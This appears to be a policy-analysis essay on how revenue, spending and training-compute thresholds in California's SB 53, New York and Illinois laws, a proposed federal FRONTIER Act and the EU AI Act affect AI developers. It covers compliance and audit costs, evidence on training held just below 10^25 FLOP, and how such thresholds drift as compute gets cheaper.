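The top tier is a sensible way to handle the most expensive duty. Averaged over three years, its thresholds are about $1.7 billion of revenue and $3.3 billion of AI spending a year. If outside assessment cost $25 million a year, a company just entering the tier would pay the equivalent of 1.5% of its revenue or 0.75% of its AI spending.

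The federal bill's middle tier starts much lower than it appears to from the dollar figures. Its revenue condition works out to less than $17 million a year, compared with $500 million under the state laws. Its spending condition works out to $333 million a year. An entrant that earns $100 million and spends $400 million on AI currently has only light duties in the three states, but would need a framework and a yearly audit under the federal bill.

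With the same illustrative $5 million cost and 20% margin, a company at the federal revenue line would need to raise its annual revenue from about $17 million to $42 million to recover the cost of crossing it. That is an increase of 150%, compared with 5% at California's line. The spending condition makes this less of a problem, because a company that spends $333 million a year on AI is unlikely to refuse customers to save $5 million. But a company must meet both conditions, so a laboratory with no revenue would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent, which leaves open part of the gap that a spending test was meant to close.

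The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts spending when a company pays or incurs it, regardless of how its accountants treat it, so a $1.2 billion purchase of chips for AI development would count immediately. The government checks each company's position on the first day of every month, and a newly large developer gets 90 days to publish its framework and hire an auditor. The three-year window makes the crossing easy to foresee, but it keeps a shrinking company in the tier longer than a one-year test would.

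The definition works against safety by counting security and evaluation as AI development spending, so a laboratory just below $1 billion moves closer to the line when it tests its models more. The EU's guidelines avoid this by leaving safety tests out of the compute count.

The bill's fines also make the middle step steeper, because they can reach $1 million per violation per day whatever the company's size. A 30-day violation could cost up to $30 million, which is almost twice the yearly revenue of a company at the bottom of the large tier but 0.3% of the revenue of a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

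### How Illinois's audits raise it

Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028, but nobody has had to buy one yet, so it has no market price. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* cites two comments on the cost of AI audits in general. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents the companies that would pay, put it at "hundreds of thousands of dollars". The Certification Working Group called it modest compared with development costs.

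Specialist salaries give another rough guide. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that AVERI, a new organisation that promotes independent audits of frontier developers, wants $13 million to fund 14 staff and two years of operations. That is about $464,000 per person per year, including overheads. At that rate, a team of five working for six months would cost nearly $1.2 million. An audit could cost more or less than this depending on its scope. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for auditors to have deep access to a company's non-public information and to check its safety claims against it, which takes far longer than reading its published documents.

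Adding $1.2 million for the audit to the Future Society's $1.5 million gives a yearly cost of $2.7 million. A company would then be better off crossing the $500 million threshold only if its revenue exceeded $513.5 million. Growing from $500 million to that level would take two weeks for a company that doubles its revenue every year, and about six and a half months for one growing by 5% a year. The audit nearly doubles the cost of crossing the threshold, but the cost is still small.

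Unlike most of the other duties, the audit would be new work for incumbents too, so an entrant would not be paying to catch up with them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found almost no role for internal audit in the companies' frameworks and only limited outside review. OpenAI, for example, required outsiders to validate its security controls but did not commit to an audit of whether it followed its framework.

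Finding an auditor may be a bigger problem than paying for one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) concludes that even California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating frontier AI. If auditors are scarce, a company that needs its first auditor within Illinois's 90-day period will have little room to bargain. It can protect itself by approaching auditors in the autumn, when it can already see that its revenue for the year will exceed $500 million.

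### Do duties in three states add up?

Most of the work of complying with the three state laws overlaps. The laws share one core template, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, so a single framework and a single release report can serve all three states with small changes. Without any overlap, a developer might pay the Future Society's $1.5 million three times, or $4.5 million. The laws also share a revenue test, so a company enters the upper tier in all three states on the same date.

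The filings do add up, because a developer must report a serious incident separately to California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's Department of Financial Services and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. New York's department may share a report with other government bodies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, but a developer can't count on that to meet another state's deadline. The developer can save effort by writing one report within 72 hours, the ordinary limit in New York and Illinois, and sending it to all three agencies. A large developer must also file ownership statements and pay fees in New York and Illinois.

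Illinois's audit is an added cost because no other state duty replaces it, though a company has to buy it only once a year. The FRONTIER Act would override closely related state rules and replace Illinois's audit with a single federal one. That would remove most of the duplication for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but a company with $100 million that meets the bill's spending condition would need a framework and an audit instead of three sets of light duties.

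## Looking for training held just below the line

A developer gives up much less by staying under a compute threshold than by staying under a revenue threshold. If the duties are costly enough, some developers that would have trained a model slightly above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP will train it slightly below instead. Once developers knew where the line was, models would cluster just under it, with few just above. The available data show no clear cluster, but only a very large one would be visible in them.

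### How to look for a cluster

The basic test is to count models in narrow bands on either side of the line. For the EU's threshold, these might be 5 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP and 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A surplus in the lower band is weak evidence by itself, because developers usually train more small models than large ones. The evidence is stronger if the surplus appears only after lawmakers announce the threshold and no similar surplus appears below a figure with no legal meaning, such as 5 × 10^24.

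Negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, but developers plan large training runs months ahead, so models from early 2024 mostly reflect decisions made before the agreement. August 2024, when the Act entered into force, is a reasonable second dividing point.

### The count around 10^25 FLOP

*Compute-intensive models*, a public table that ranks models by Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute, allows a rough version of this test up to March 2025. The counts below exclude four models made by further training an existing one.

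| Release date | 0.5 to 1 × 10^25 | 1 to 2 × 10^25 | 2 to 4 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before December 2023 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| December 2023 to July 2024 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| August 2024 to March 2025 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 8 | 10 |

In total, 11 models fall just below the line and 8 just above it. If each model were equally likely to land in either band, the lower band would get 11 or more of the 19 about 32% of the time. Including the four omitted models would raise the lower band's count to 15, but a company that adapts Meta's Llama did not choose how much compute Meta used. The period before December 2023 has only one model in each band, which is too few for a baseline.

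The last period looks more like bunching, with five models just below the line, none just above it and four further up. If a model near the line were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of all five landing below would be 1 in 32. But if one of the five estimates is wrong and that model belongs above the line, the relevant chance is that of at least four of the five landing below, which is about 1 in 5.

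There are also ordinary explanations for why the five models fall just below the line. Meta and NVIDIA trained two of them, and each company had already released a model well above 10^25 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters, the same as the Llama 3 model it released in April 2024. The compute estimate for Amazon's Nova Pro is a guess based on how fast Amazon serves it. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 includes Huawei's Pangu Ultra at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the gap above the line did not last.

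Comparing the EU's line with two figures that have no legal meaning also shows little sign of bunching. The bands in this comparison are narrower, running from two-thirds of each figure to one and a half times it, and cover the whole period.

| Figure tested | Models just below | Models just above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 (no legal meaning) | 9 | 6 |
| 10^25 (EU threshold) | 9 | 5 |
| 2 × 10^25 (no legal meaning) | 3 | 5 |

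The surplus below the EU's threshold is almost the same as the surplus below 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Part of the surplus below the EU's threshold comes from a popular model size. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and four of the nine models just below the threshold are roughly this size. Developers have a technical reason to choose it, because a model this large should fit on one server, according to a note in the table, while Meta's 405-billion-parameter model has to be split across two.

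### How large a cluster could the data reveal?

The two wider bands contain 19 models, and at least 14 would have to fall below the line for the result to be unlikely by chance at the usual 5% standard. If the models would have split evenly without the law, the test would have an 80% chance of reaching that result only if developers had moved about 57% of the models that would have landed just above the line to just below it. If they had moved a quarter, the test would detect the shift only about one time in five. Detecting a shift of a quarter reliably would take about 100 models in the two bands.

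Those figures don't account for errors in the estimates. Epoch AI labels its records by confidence, and a "confident" record may be wrong by a factor of 3, a "likely" one by 10 and a "speculative" one by 30. Only 6 of the 19 models are labeled "confident", and even a factor of 3 is wider than a band. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the 90% range runs from 3.2 × 10^24 to 2.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which covers both bands. Errors like these move estimates across the line in both directions, so a real cluster just below it would look smaller than it is.

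Many models are also missing, because Epoch AI has a compute figure for only 38% of the models in its database. When it listed the models above the EU's threshold, it found 22 more that it believed were below the threshold but could not rule out. That is more than the two bands contain together. A model deliberately kept below the line would probably be among those 22 if its developer published few details.

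The period is also poorly suited to the test. No EU duty for these models applied until August 2025, and models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply, so a developer releasing a model in 2024 had little to gain from keeping its training under the line. Models released since August 2025 would make a better sample, but the leading developers now publish too little about their training.

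### Too few models near 10^26 FLOP

Epoch estimates that five models were trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and only one, Claude Opus 4, with between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26. All six predate Newsom's signing of SB 53, though President Biden's executive order had used the same 10^26 threshold from October 2023 to January 2025.

The estimates can't support a conclusion about even one of these models. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly below its figure for GPT-5, but elsewhere it judges that GPT-4.5 very likely took more compute than GPT-5. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes GPT-4.5 as a tenfold increase in pre-training over GPT-4. Multiplying Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 by ten gives 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, about twice the threshold.

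xAI, at least, did not wait for Biden's order to end. It released Grok-3, the first known model above 10^26 FLOP, four weeks after President Trump revoked the order. The estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP assumes a cluster of 100,000 chips. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, the training would have taken 134 days, and even at twice that speed it would have started in December 2024. The order required only reports, however, so xAI's choice tells us little about more expensive duties.

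The leaders' largest training runs have since reached roughly 10^27 FLOP, so any developer still training just below the 10^26 threshold uses only about a tenth as much compute.

### What developers have said

A developer's own account would be better evidence than any count of models. Moonshot's president attributed its focus on efficiency to a shortage of computing power, which is unrelated to legal thresholds. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives commercial and technical reasons for OpenAI's decision to train GPT-5 with less compute. A company that held back for legal reasons might prefer not to say so, since the Commission can still place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the upper tier.

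Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) warned that developers could have an incentive to "game" compute thresholds instead of reducing risks. Cohere had an interest in the debate, and it described gaming as a possible consequence without claiming that any named company had done it.

A developer can also respond to European rules by keeping a model out of Europe, which would not show up as bunching just below the threshold. The licence for Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, trained with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, does not cover the EU, according to a note in *Compute-intensive models*. The note gives no reason for the exclusion.

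### Compute is a cost that firms already want to cut

Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the case for entity-based regulation, explained in 2024 why avoidance would be hard to identify. In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, he compared compute thresholds with American banking rules that vary with a bank's capital. Such rules can distort a bank's decisions, but companies generally want to grow more than they want to avoid regulation. Compute, by contrast, is an expense. A developer that can get the same result with less compute will do so even without a law, and a compute threshold gives it one more reason.

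Ball thought this applied at both ends of the industry. Startups, universities and Chinese companies have little compute and must use it well, while for OpenAI and Google even a tiny gain in efficiency can save millions of dollars. He cited a Cohere model that, a year after the original GPT-4, outperformed it with about one-eighteenth of the parameters, as an example of how fast efficiency improves.

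Suppose a startup plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, then finds that better data would let it train an equally good model with 9 × 10^24. At $2 per chip-hour, the smaller run would save about $4.2 million in computing. If it also avoided $3 million in compliance costs, the total saving would be $7.2 million. The threshold affects the decision only if preparing the better data costs between $4.2 million and $7.2 million. The startup would make the change anyway if the data cost less, and wouldn't make it if the data cost more. If the startup does make the change, a database will list the model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP whether or not the law affected the decision.

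Heim and Koessler see less of a problem, since a developer that stops training early usually gets a weaker, less risky model. They regard improvements in efficiency as gradual technical progress, not circumvention. This is a good answer for a developer that accepts a weaker model, but it does not help a regulator faced with the startup in the example, whose model is as capable as the one it first planned.

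The incentive Ball describes is stronger for a company content to match last year's leaders at a lower price than for one trying to lead the field. Developers want to use less compute for a given level of ability, but they often use the savings to train more capable models, and Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has kept growing about fivefold a year. A company trying to lead would fall far behind if it stopped at a fixed compute threshold.

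### DeepSeek just below 10^25 FLOP

Pre-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, 6% below the EU's threshold, so it looks like the best candidate for deliberate bunching, but its design saves far more compute than it needed to stay under the threshold. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model has 1.6 trillion parameters and activates only 49 billion for each token. By the six-FLOP rule, using every parameter for each token would have taken about 33 times as much compute. DeepSeek had used the same approach in V3, which activates 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, and export controls give the company a strong reason to save compute.

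The law could still have influenced the last few percent of pre-training. At V4-Pro's size, about 34 trillion tokens would have brought pre-training to 10^25 FLOP, and DeepSeek reports using more than 32 trillion. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it stopped there because of the threshold, its budget or the supply of good data.

V4-Pro may be above the line, because the EU also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Compute-intensive models* puts the training added to V3 to make R1, DeepSeek's earlier reasoning model, at 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 13% of V3's own compute. A similar share for V4-Pro would bring its total to about 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP.

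Limited budgets can keep other challengers below the line, regardless of the law. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that MiniMax spent 22.6% of its $141 million research-computing budget on final training runs, and Z.ai 12.3% of its $216 million. MiniMax therefore spent about $32 million and Z.ai about $27 million on final runs for all the models they released in a year. A single run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14 million, roughly half of either sum.

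### From pre-training to reinforcement learning and inference

Until about September 2024, most language models used roughly 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in all later training. New reinforcement learning methods then made the later training much more useful. Epoch AI estimates that these methods could cut the pre-training needed for the same performance about tenfold. In its example, spending on pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million, while spending on later training stays at $2 million.

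The same change could bring a model below a legal threshold without anyone intending it. A model that once needed 5 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 5 × 10^23 FLOP of later training would need 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP in total, a little over half of the EU's threshold.

OpenAI made this shift with GPT-5. Epoch AI attributes it to better returns on reinforcement learning, pressure from competitors, and too little time and compute for larger experiments. In September 2025, it also predicted that OpenAI's next main model would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. Leading runs have grown again, which fits a technical explanation for the earlier fall better than an attempt to stay under a line.

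Inference, the computing a model uses to answer questions after training, raises a different problem because it does not count towards any of these thresholds. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing threshold rules and finds none that imposes a duty on inference. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much compute for each answer. These figures are illustrative, and few customers would pay for that much computing on ordinary questions, but the expense might be acceptable for a small number of valuable or dangerous tasks.

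### How drafters respond

Developers who train below the threshold to avoid regulation look like those who do so to economise, so drafters mostly write rules that do not depend on motive. Most of these rules also affect entrants that never tried to avoid regulation.

The EU counts later phases of training towards the compute total. Recital 111 of the Act, which Heim and Koessler quote, includes methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The words "prior to deployment" exclude inference. Defining compute by its purpose keeps the rule useful when developers move work from one phase of training to another, though it somewhat disadvantages small developers that rely on the later phases.

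Drafters also combine affiliates' figures, as in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, so that a company cannot stay below a threshold by splitting itself up. Such a rule does not affect an independent startup, because it has no affiliates.

Some laws cover training that has only begun. SB 53 applies to a developer that has started a run intended to exceed 10^26 FLOP, so the developer can't postpone its duties until the model is finished. A startup that runs out of money halfway through such a run would already be a frontier developer, though it would have few duties if it never released the model.

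The EU covers models below the line by designation, which leaves more to the regulator's judgement. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. This power gives a developer with a dangerous model less reason to stay below the line, but it also means that a startup with a harmless model can't rely on the compute number alone to know whether it will be covered.

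Inference would be harder to cover, because the amount of compute it uses depends on how customers use a model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* proposes covering models above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, plus models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if their later training lets them benefit from heavy inference. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million. Without a revenue or spending condition, that rule would apply to many of the startups that thresholds are meant to exempt.

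### Who would gain from training below the line?

An efficient entrant would gain most from staying just below the EU's line. If it can build a competitive model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, it avoids a compliance bill that could equal a large part of its computing cost, while a leader training with 10^27 FLOP has to pay. Avoidance then helps competition but leaves a capable model without the stricter duties.

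If an entrant stays below the line by accepting a weaker model, incumbents gain. The entrant saves a few million dollars but competes with them less effectively, much as it would if the compliance cost itself had kept it small. This kind of avoidance supports the moat argument, but counting models cannot distinguish it from the efficient kind.

Incumbents can use the lower tier too. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably all below 10^25 FLOP because they are small. A company with a large model can use it as a teacher for smaller ones, and the EU doesn't count the teacher's training compute toward the smaller model's total. An entrant without its own teacher may need more compute to reach the same quality, unless it can learn from an open-weight model. But the incumbent must still meet the full duties for its large model, so exempting the small ones removes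 only part of its compliance costs.

Finding ways to save compute takes research, and the leading companies can spend more on it. OpenAI's research-computing budget was $5 billion in 2024, about 35 times MiniMax's. Followers can make up some of the difference by copying what works, and Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in the share of spending that goes to final training runs. MiniMax's share is higher than OpenAI's, which fits the idea, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and the evidence from three companies is inconclusive.

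Under the state laws, training just below 10^26 FLOP would do little for new entrants or incumbents. A startup with less than $500 million in revenue would avoid only light duties, and a leading developer would have to give up about nine-tenths of the compute its best models now use.

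## Keeping the line at the frontier as training gets cheaper

A threshold set at a fixed number of FLOP doesn't rise as leading models use more compute. In 2024, Heim and Koessler placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. They called a threshold between 10^24 and 10^25 very cautious because it left a large margin of safety while people were still unsure what such models could do. It was also the most likely to burden companies whose models turned out to be harmless. Leading models now take roughly 10^27 FLOP. If the ranges rise with them, the EU's unchanged threshold of 10^25 is now at the bottom of the very cautious range.

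Cheaper chips and larger budgets bring more companies above a fixed compute threshold. Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let companies reach the same capability while staying below it.

### More companies can afford to cross

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. AI chips have delivered about 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023. Larger budgets therefore explain most of the growth in frontier compute, but a startup with a fixed budget gains compute only from cheaper chips.

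The price of $2 per chip-hour in the earlier examples is now a little low. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an actual rental price of $2.74 an hour for Nvidia's H100 chip in mid-October, and a median advertised price of $3.53. At $2.74, the 69 million chip-hours needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP cost $190 million. Two years of improvement at 49% a year would divide that cost by 1.49², or 2.22. Epoch AI puts the likely range of yearly improvement at 36% to 66%, which gives the following costs in 2026 dollars.

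| | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | $19 million | $190 million |
| October 2028, at 36% a year | $10 million | $103 million |
| October 2028, at 49% a year | $8.6 million | $86 million |
| October 2028, at 66% a year | $6.9 million | $69 million |
| October 2028, if renters see no improvement | $19 million | $190 million |

A startup that can spend $10 million on one training run gets about 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP today. If compute per dollar grows at the middle rate of 49% a year, the same money would buy 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2028, which is over the EU's 10^25 threshold. A 10^26 threshold would stay out of the startup's reach for much longer, because a 10^26 run won't cost what a 10^25 run costs now until 2032.

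The table includes the last row because Epoch measured what buyers pay for chips, while rents have recently risen. The price history on SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* page shows the H100 index falling from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to about $2.80 in mid-2025, when it stops falling. One series of contract prices rose from $1.45–1.95 in October 2025 to $2.10–2.70 in April 2026. Newer chips do more work per hour, but they have also become more expensive to rent. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found that the median price for the newest generation rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, although the mix of chips on offer changed over that period. If demand keeps rents this high, startups that rent will cross the line later than the chip trend suggests, and companies that own their chips will get most of the benefit.

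### The same capability for less compute

Estimates of how fast training methods are improving are very uncertain. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. In a 2026 review of the evidence, its best guess was a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

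Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year, but that measure holds the data and model size fixed, so it leaves out gains from better data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the least training compute used so far to reach each capability level, which is closer to what matters to a developer trying to catch up. Both approaches rely on few data points, and the compute figures for many of the models are estimates.

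Which models a threshold exempts depends heavily on which estimate is right. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 1.6-fold a year, matching a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would take 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP in 2028, which is below the state laws' threshold but above the EU's. If it falls tenfold a year, matching that model would take 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds, and the computing would cost less than $1 million.

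Entrants may not get the full benefit of these gains. Epoch describes experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. These were tiny models, but if the pattern holds at larger scales, improvements help the largest training runs most. Epoch also thinks much of the progress comes from better data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions. However, distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, helps entrants. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the original training compute.

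### Up or down?

Lawmakers have to lower the threshold as methods improve if they want it to keep marking the same level of capability, but they have to raise it as chips get cheaper if they want it to stay above the training runs that small companies can afford. Heim and Koessler point out that better methods can also justify raising the threshold, because these methods let more startups and universities train capable models, and a falling threshold would cover all of them. Cheaper chips don't change how dangerous a model of a given size is, so a regulator that raises the threshold only because chips are cheaper is accepting more risk in exchange for a lighter regulatory burden.

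With the rates above, each aim leads to a very different number two years from now.

| Aim | Change each year | 10^25 becomes | 10^26 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cost to reach the line | × 1.49 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| Same distance from the largest model | × 5 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| Same capability at the line | ÷ 10 | 10^23 | 10^24 |

The bottom row is the least certain. If the yearly gain were twofold instead of tenfold, the EU's threshold would fall only to 2.5 × 10^24, and if it were fiftyfold, the threshold would fall to 4 × 10^21. At the tenfold rate, the compute to train a model at the EU's new threshold would cost about $86,000 in 2028, so a rule that tracked capability by compute alone would cover almost anyone who trains a general model.

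Heim and Koessler also give nontechnical reasons for changing the threshold. Regulators could raise it if they learn that models of a certain size are harmless, or if society gets better at defending itself against misuse. They could lower it if attackers become more numerous or more capable.

### How many models will pass each line?

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip performance and training time. It then estimated how many models would exceed each threshold by assuming that their training compute would be distributed relative to the largest run much as it had been since 2010. Its middle scenario had 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. For 2027, its low and high scenarios gave about 10 and 80.

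A separate 2025 forecast uses the same database of notable models to project how releases will be distributed by training compute and how many will exceed each threshold. Its 90% confidence intervals for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Epoch's middle scenario has roughly 140 models above the higher threshold at that date, near the top of the forecast's range.

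The data so far don't show which forecast is better. Epoch's estimates for individual models put only three above 10^26 FLOP (Grok-3, Grok 4 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4), far short of the 30 expected by January 2027 and below even the low scenario. But the leading developers have mostly stopped publishing the details needed for an estimate. Their largest runs are at roughly 10^27 FLOP, so the true count is surely higher than three. A count of ten is easy to believe, but reaching 30 would take many releases from companies outside the leading group.

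The evidence is better for 10^25. Epoch AI had found 33 models above that threshold by mid-2025, a little over two years after GPT-4, or about 15 a year. If that pace had continued, there would be about 55 now and 85 by the end of 2028, below the forecast's range of 103 to 306. Reaching 103 would take about 20 a year and reaching 306 nearly 80, so releases would have to speed up to reach even the low end.

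There are fewer developers than models. The 33 models came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. If each developer again makes two or three models, the forecast for 2028 implies between 37 and 111 developers worldwide. But the database includes only notable models, and Epoch warns that for thresholds far below the frontier, the true total could be four times as high or more. Four times as high would mean roughly 150 to 450 developers, many of them little known.

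On these figures, Sacks's prediction that a 10^25 threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley is too strong for this decade. On compute alone, the threshold will reach ordinary startups that train their own general-purpose models, and by 2028 the computing for one such model may cost less than $10 million. But even 450 developers worldwide is a small fraction of AI startups, most of which build on models that other companies trained.

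Adding the financial condition from Anthropic's June framework would exempt almost all of these startups, however cheap chips become. The rule would then cover only the leaders, a few fast-growing challengers and some large companies from other industries.

### Dollar thresholds move too

Inflation slowly lowers the real value of any threshold written in fixed dollars. At about 3% a year, $500 million in 2028 will buy what $471 million buys today, so SB 53's revenue threshold falls by about 6% in real terms over two years. A drafter can fix this by tying the figure to a price index.

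The growth of the industry matters far more. Epoch found in 2025 that AI revenue was close to tripling each year. At that pace, a company with $56 million in revenue this year would reach $500 million in 2028, and lawmakers would have to raise the line to $4.5 billion to keep covering only companies of the same relative size. Similarly, a developer that spends $82 million on research this year and increases its budget as fast as frontier training costs have risen would pass $1 billion in 2028.

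This growth is much less of a problem for entrants than the drift of a compute line. For a company that reaches $500 million in revenue, a $5 million compliance bill is 1% of revenue whether it gets there today or in 2028. At a compute threshold, the burden grows as training gets cheaper. An illustrative $3 million compliance bill equals 16% of the computing cost of a 10^25 run at October's price and would equal 35% in 2028 at the middle rate. Regulators therefore have good reason to adjust a revenue line only for inflation, while a compute line without a financial condition needs regular attention.

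### Who can move the line?

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary for it "to reflect the state of the art". The Commission does this through a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within a few months. The article lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, but doesn't specify whether either should raise or lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler read the Act as targeting a moving frontier, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. On that reading, the threshold should have risen by now, but it is still 10^25 in the consolidated text.

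National governments would be the most likely to lobby for a higher threshold. France and Germany already argued for their own developers in 2023, and they have a formal say through the Council. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would free companies in the position of Mistral or Moonshot AI from the presumption while still covering the leaders, so entrants would gain most. The leaders would gain something too, because their smaller models would no longer be covered. An incumbent that wanted protection from new competitors would argue for lowering the threshold as training methods improve. Safety groups could sincerely make the same argument, and the Commission would have trouble telling the two motives apart.

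California chose a weaker procedure. Its Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature each year whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The recommendations take effect only if the legislature passes a new law. *Trust but Verify*, the November report on implementing SB 53 by Singer, Ziosi and others, describes which companies to cover as one of the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

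An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The September 2025 amendments removed that power "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which does not say who asked for the change or why. One plausible reason is predictability, since the official who enforces the law could otherwise have extended it to a company planning a large training run. But the amendments also prevent the Attorney General from raising the thresholds to spare growing companies.

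Requiring a vote protects entrants from a sudden tightening, but it also gives every trade association and safety group a second chance to lobby after the department reports. Probably nothing will change. If the 10^26 line stays fixed, more small developers will cross it each year, though SB 53 gives them only light duties until they reach $500 million in revenue. Inaction would therefore harm entrants much less in California than in the EU.

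Federal rulemaking would be faster, as President Biden's executive order showed before its repeal. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly, in consultation with the secretaries of state, defence and energy and the director of national intelligence, but gave no criteria for doing so. Heim and Koessler suggested that the department consider updates at least every couple of months. An agency with that much discretion depends on outsiders for facts about training runs, which the leading developers know most about. They also have the staff to answer every request for comment, while some startups have no lawyer. This probably gives incumbents more influence than they would have over a public vote, and they could use it to keep the line low enough to cover rivals or to raise it above their own smaller models. A new administration can also undo an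 agency's work quickly, which leaves entrants unsure what rules they will face when they finish a model.

Lawmakers can avoid most of these decisions by defining the line relative to the largest model trained so far. A law might cover any model trained with more than a tenth of that model's compute. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, that line would rise from about 10^26 FLOP now to 2.5 × 10^27 in 2028, when training a model at the line would cost about $2 billion in computing at the projected chip price. Under the separate forecast described above, a rule of this kind would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, while the number above a fixed line would grow every year. Raising a fixed line once helps much less. In Epoch's projection, the count above 10^27 FLOP starts about a year later than the count above 10^26, but it still passes 100 by 2030.

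Entrants gain most from a relative line, because it exempts any company whose models use less than a tenth of the largest model's training compute. The line rises whenever someone trains a larger model and never falls, so a company that plans a training run below it will stay exempt. But a relative line is worse for safety than a fixed one, because it lets exempt models improve faster. If methods become ten times more efficient each year and the line rises fivefold, the most capable exempt model improves each year as much as it would from fifty times more compute with unchanged methods. With a fixed line, it improves as much as it would from ten times more. The regulator would need a separate power, like the EU's designation of individual models, to cover a dangerous model below the line.

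A relative line also depends on a number that developers may keep secret. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a line set at a tenth of the maximum would be 5 × 10^25. If the true maximum is 10^27, the line is twice as high. A startup planning a run of 7 × 10^25 FLOP could not tell whether the law would cover it unless the regulator collected the figures in confidence and published the resulting threshold. Lobbying would then shift to the details of the formula, such as whether the fraction should be a tenth or a third and whether models used only internally should count. The leading developers would have a direct interest in whether internal models count, since disclosing a very large one would raise the line and could exempt most of the models they sell.
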